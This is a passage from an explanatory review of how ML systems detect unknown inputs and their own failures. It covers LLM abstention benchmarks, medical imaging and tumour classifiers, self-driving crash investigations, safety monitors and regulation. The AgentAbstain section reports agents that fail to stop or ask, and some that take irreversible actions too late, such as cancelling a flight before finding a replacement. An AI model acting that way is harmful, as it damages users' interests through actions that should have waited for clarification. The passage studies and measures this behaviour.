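| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across all eight models. The increase was statistically significant for two of them, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

The difficulty of the questions can explain part of the result for the models that made many errors, since removing the correct answer shouldn't change the behavior of a model that couldn't identify it. But it doesn't explain the result for ChatGPT Astra, which was right about nine times in ten when it chose an answer in the first version. When the correct answer was missing, it abstained 11 points more often but gave wrong answers 23 points more often. It seems to have often chosen the best of the remaining options, much as softmax does, even though it could have declined.

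Language models wrote and checked the test's questions without expert review, and some of the options marked wrong may be defensible. The test also measures only how models respond to a list of options, so it doesn't show how often they would make something up in ordinary conversation.

Errors can do more harm when a model acts on a user's behalf. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single problem, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, that meant the model should stop or ask. A model passed a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero.

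The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 of the 17 models passed fewer than half. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't consistently better at stopping when they should. Some stopped too late, for example by cancelling a flight and only then finding that no suitable replacement existed. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark's software can generate new tasks, which should help prevent later models from being tested on tasks they were trained on.

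### What has scale done to each of the four failures?

The main benefit of scale has been better features. Models trained on broader data, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, learn many distinctions that a single labelled dataset doesn't require. The gain is smaller in specialised fields, where Yang, Kar and colleagues found that a detector using DINOv2's features still missed most new classes from the same dataset. Language models can also rely on cues that have little to do with the answer, such as the memorised wording of a test question.

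Overconfidence has decreased on known inputs. Newer image classifiers are better calibrated, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But even with the largest DINOv2 model, more than half of near unknowns still pass the usual MSP threshold. Overconfidence also takes a new form in language models, which make fluent, specific statements about things that don't exist.

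The biggest change is that models now have ways to reject an input. Users can add labels to a vision-language model, and a language model can decline in words. Deciding when to use these options is still difficult, and the results from *AbstentionBench* and *AgentAbstain* suggest that larger or generally more capable models aren't reliably better at it.

The evidence on small input changes is mixed. DINOv2 was more stable than ResNet-50 under one-pixel shifts, but OpenCLIP wasn't, despite its much larger training set. Larger vision-language models were no more stable than smaller ones. Language models are also sensitive to wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording benchmark questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points in both law and ethics, the largest drops of any subject. This suggests that some of the original accuracy came from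 memorised questions.

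## How well does detection work outside benchmarks?

Benchmarks usually contain many unknown inputs, but these may be rare in ordinary use. The table shows how a detector's alarms on 10,000 inputs change as unknown inputs become rarer, using the earlier example of a detector that accepts 95% of known inputs and 60% of unknown ones.

| Share of inputs that are unknown | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
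|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 250 | 89% |
| 10% | 400 | 450 | 47% |
| 1% | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

At 1%, a person who spends a minute checking each of the 535 alarms needs about nine hours to find 40 unknown inputs. People who see a dozen false alarms for every correct one may also stop taking the alarms seriously. An automatic response, such as braking a car, is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one unknown input outweighs the harm from about 12 false alarms.

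Even if the detector caught all 100 unknown inputs, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 40, it would have to reject at most 0.4% of known inputs instead of 5%. Moving the threshold alone wouldn't achieve this, because a threshold that rejects fewer known inputs also lets more unknown inputs through.

### Finding failures in liver scans

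In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a system that a cancer hospital in Texas already uses to outline the liver on CT scans. The outlines help doctors measure the organ and plan surgery. Five networks, trained on different parts of the same 2,840 scans, produce each outline together.

The researchers set the detectors' thresholds on scans from 400 patients, then tested the detectors on scans from 400 other patients in the hospital's internal database and 100 in an external one. The data came from 73 sites in 8 countries, and the external set alone covered 69 sites in 7 countries. Three medical readers judged the test outlines, and an outline counted as a failure if most of them thought it needed major editing.

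The internal set had 13 failures and the external set had five. The most common cause was an enlarged left lobe, and others included large cysts and widespread tumours. Every scan showed a liver, so the study measured how well detectors find bad outputs, not new classes.

The best score was a new one that compares the five networks' outlines. For each pair of networks, it measures the fraction of the two liver surfaces that lies within 2 millimetres of each other, then averages over all pairs. The table compares it with five other scores. The counts are approximate and combine both test sets.

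| Detection score | Failures caught (of 18) | Good outlines flagged (of 482) | AUROC, internal | AUROC, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9 | 123 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 4 | 96 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 3 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 15 | 187 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Agreement in volume | 16 | 112 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Agreement in surface | 18 | 68 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The three scores that compare the networks did much better than the three that use only the output probabilities or logits. They also add little computation here, because the system already runs all five networks on every scan.

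Even with the best score, only about one alarm in five was correct. That could still be useful, since a doctor would check 86 scans instead of 500. The score caught all 18 failures, but 18 is too few to show that it catches nearly everything. A detector that catches only 85% of failures would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty.

### Why thresholds are hard to set and maintain

Bennett and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the share of failures caught minus the share of good outlines flagged. This rule does not account for how rare failures are, so it can produce many false alarms.

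The thresholds also worked less well on scans from elsewhere. The surface score flagged 12% of good outlines in the internal set but 23% in the external one, although its AUROC rose from 0.97 to 1.00. It ranked the external scans almost perfectly, but its threshold was too strict for them, a problem that AUROC alone doesn't reveal.

Setting a threshold properly requires examples of failures from the place where the system will be used. If 3% of outlines fail, a doctor would have to review about 1,700 scans to find 50 failures. Bennett and colleagues warn that a threshold may also stop working well when developers update the network, and the hospital would then have to collect failures again. They studied only one version of the network, so they didn't measure this effect.

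Doctors also disagree about what counts as a failure. One radiologist labelled all the scans used to set the thresholds and judged 13% of the outlines to be failures. The same radiologist judged 10% and 12% to be failures on the two test sets, but the rates by majority vote were only 3% and 5%.

### Tumour types missing from the training data

Tumour classification provides a clearer test with new classes. Some hospitals use classifiers that identify a tumour from its DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between tumour types. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) collected 33 tumour samples from outside the training data that a classifier in clinical use had mislabelled. The classifier's confidence was above 0.9, the threshold for clinical use, for 14 of them.

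The researchers chose these samples because the classifier had failed on them, so 14 out of 33 isn't an estimate of how often a new tumour type gets a confident label. The samples do show that the error happens in real medical use, where a wrong diagnosis could lead to the wrong treatment.

Alom and colleagues then tested detectors that use the features of a network trained on 65 classes of sarcoma, a group of cancers of bone and soft tissue. Their preferred score measures how far a new sample's features point away from the main directions of all the classes' features. With brain tumours as the unknowns, it reached an AUROC of 0.976, and the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.974. On the 33 clinical samples, the preferred score had an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.98.

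These results are promising, but the test was probably easier than clinical practice. Most brain tumours differ greatly from sarcomas. In the clinical test, the known tumours came from a research collection and the unknown ones from a hospital, so the detector may have responded partly to differences in how laboratories handled the samples. If so, it could also reject the hospital's samples of known tumour types.

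### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.

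| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
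| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away, and the car could have stopped in roughly 40 metres within the software's own limits on braking. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently tracked her and labelled her as one.

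The software had a reject option, the label "other", but using it made the car less cautious. The software treated objects with this label as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. An extra class improves safety only if the rest of the system responds to it sensibly.

When the software finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

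The NTSB's investigation summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, attributes the crash mainly to the car's human operator rather than to perception. The probable cause was that she was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road, and the contributing factors include Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of operators. Pedestrians were a known class, so the crash is an example of unstable labels and a badly designed response to them, not of a new class that received a confident label.

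### More recent driving cases

False alarms also influenced the design of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. Above 65 mph, its cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that it has never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and that unnecessary sudden braking endangers other traffic.

In early 2024, two cars using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, at about 75 and 72 mph, killing three people. Neither car braked before the impact. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. The system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car contributed to the first crash, in San Antonio. The driver's speeding and Ford's failure to limit the speed contributed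 to the second, in Philadelphia. Stopped cars aren't unknown objects either, but these crashes show how dangerous it can be to avoid false alarms by ignoring a whole category of detections.

Other recent cases say less about detection:

- Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the US road safety regulator is investigating a driver-assistance system after five crashes into stopped vehicles. An investigation is not a finding about the cause.
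- According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), the same regulator is asking whether a software update stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. A car could recognise a bus and still break the rule.
- Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports.

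First accounts of a crash can also be wrong. After a fatal crash in Texas, the driver told police that Tesla's self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

### How engineers build monitors around networks

Because a network's own confidence is unreliable, engineers can add a safety monitor, a separate component that checks the system while it runs and triggers corrective action when needed. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) explains that detection is only one part of designing a monitor. Engineers must also decide which threats matter, turn safety goals into conditions the monitor can check, choose a response and test the whole arrangement.

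For a factory robot, the goal might be never to hit a person. The monitor can check this by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can slow by 2 metres per second every second needs 1 metre to stop, so it must brake before any obstacle is that close. This check also works for unknown objects because it doesn't depend on identifying the obstacle.

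Recognising a pedestrian in a camera image is harder to check because no simple sensor provides the answer. The monitor then has to examine the network's input, internal features or output, using detection scores such as MSP and the Mahalanobis score.

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. If a camera fails, a backup sensor may help. But the network has no correct label for an object from a new class, so Ferreira and colleagues say the response shouldn't depend on getting a better prediction. The system could stop or hand control to a person, but a handover works only if that person has enough time and is paying attention.

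Ferreira and colleagues also argue that tests should measure how many wrong predictions a monitor catches, not how many unfamiliar inputs it flags. Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless, such as a skin photograph with ink on it that the network still diagnoses correctly, and networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. The liver study followed this approach.

Tesla's driver-assistance system has a monitor that should warn the driver when camera visibility is poor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The system failed to detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before the impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that an updated monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA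 has moved the case to a more detailed investigation and hasn't yet decided whether the system is defective. These crashes involved failures to detect covariate shift, since the road users belonged to familiar classes.

### What do regulators ask for?

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla must say which kinds of poor visibility the system can recognise and drive through, which make it hand over control, and which it cannot recognise. The agency also asks how long the system takes during a handover to recognise the problem, warn the driver and switch itself off, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare.

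These questions are part of one investigation, not a rule for all manufacturers, and they concern poor visibility rather than new kinds of object. A company can list the conditions its system fails to recognise only if its engineers have already thought of them.

ISO 21448, an international safety standard for driving systems, requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). Developers must also keep monitoring the system in use to check their risk estimate and find new risks as the world changes. For example, many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, so a network trained on them would generally label scooter riders as pedestrians.

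Under the standard, the seriousness of such errors depends on their consequences. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that encounters an unfamiliar road sign ordering drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the label is wrong but the car still behaves safely.

After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended that the US government issue guidelines on how carmakers should handle the known limitations of partly automated systems. The agency also wants these cars to record more data, including warnings and system faults. A new federal standard for automatic braking covers stationary vehicles at night, which both crashes involved.

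### How often do such failures happen?

Crash investigations can't show how often detection fails outside benchmarks, because investigators know neither how many failures occurred nor how many unfamiliar inputs the system received.

Errors that don't cause a crash usually go unreported, and even the count of crashes is incomplete. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of crashes involving partly automated cars probably omits some, partly because Ford's cars didn't send the company direct evidence of a crash, such as airbag deployment. NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data could also have led to under-reporting.

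Counting unfamiliar inputs is even harder, because a system that mistakes an unknown object for a known one also records it as known. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly distance driven in each mode, which would let the agency calculate crashes per mile. But that rate would not measure how often a network mislabels objects, because it could mislabel thousands for every crash.

A better method is to have people check a random sample of all inputs, including those the detector accepted. The liver study did this on a small scale by sampling patients without regard to the alarms, so its failure rates of 3% and 5% are real estimates for scans of that kind. Rarer failures require a much larger sample. If 1% of inputs are unknown, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten, too few to measure a detector's success rate with any precision.
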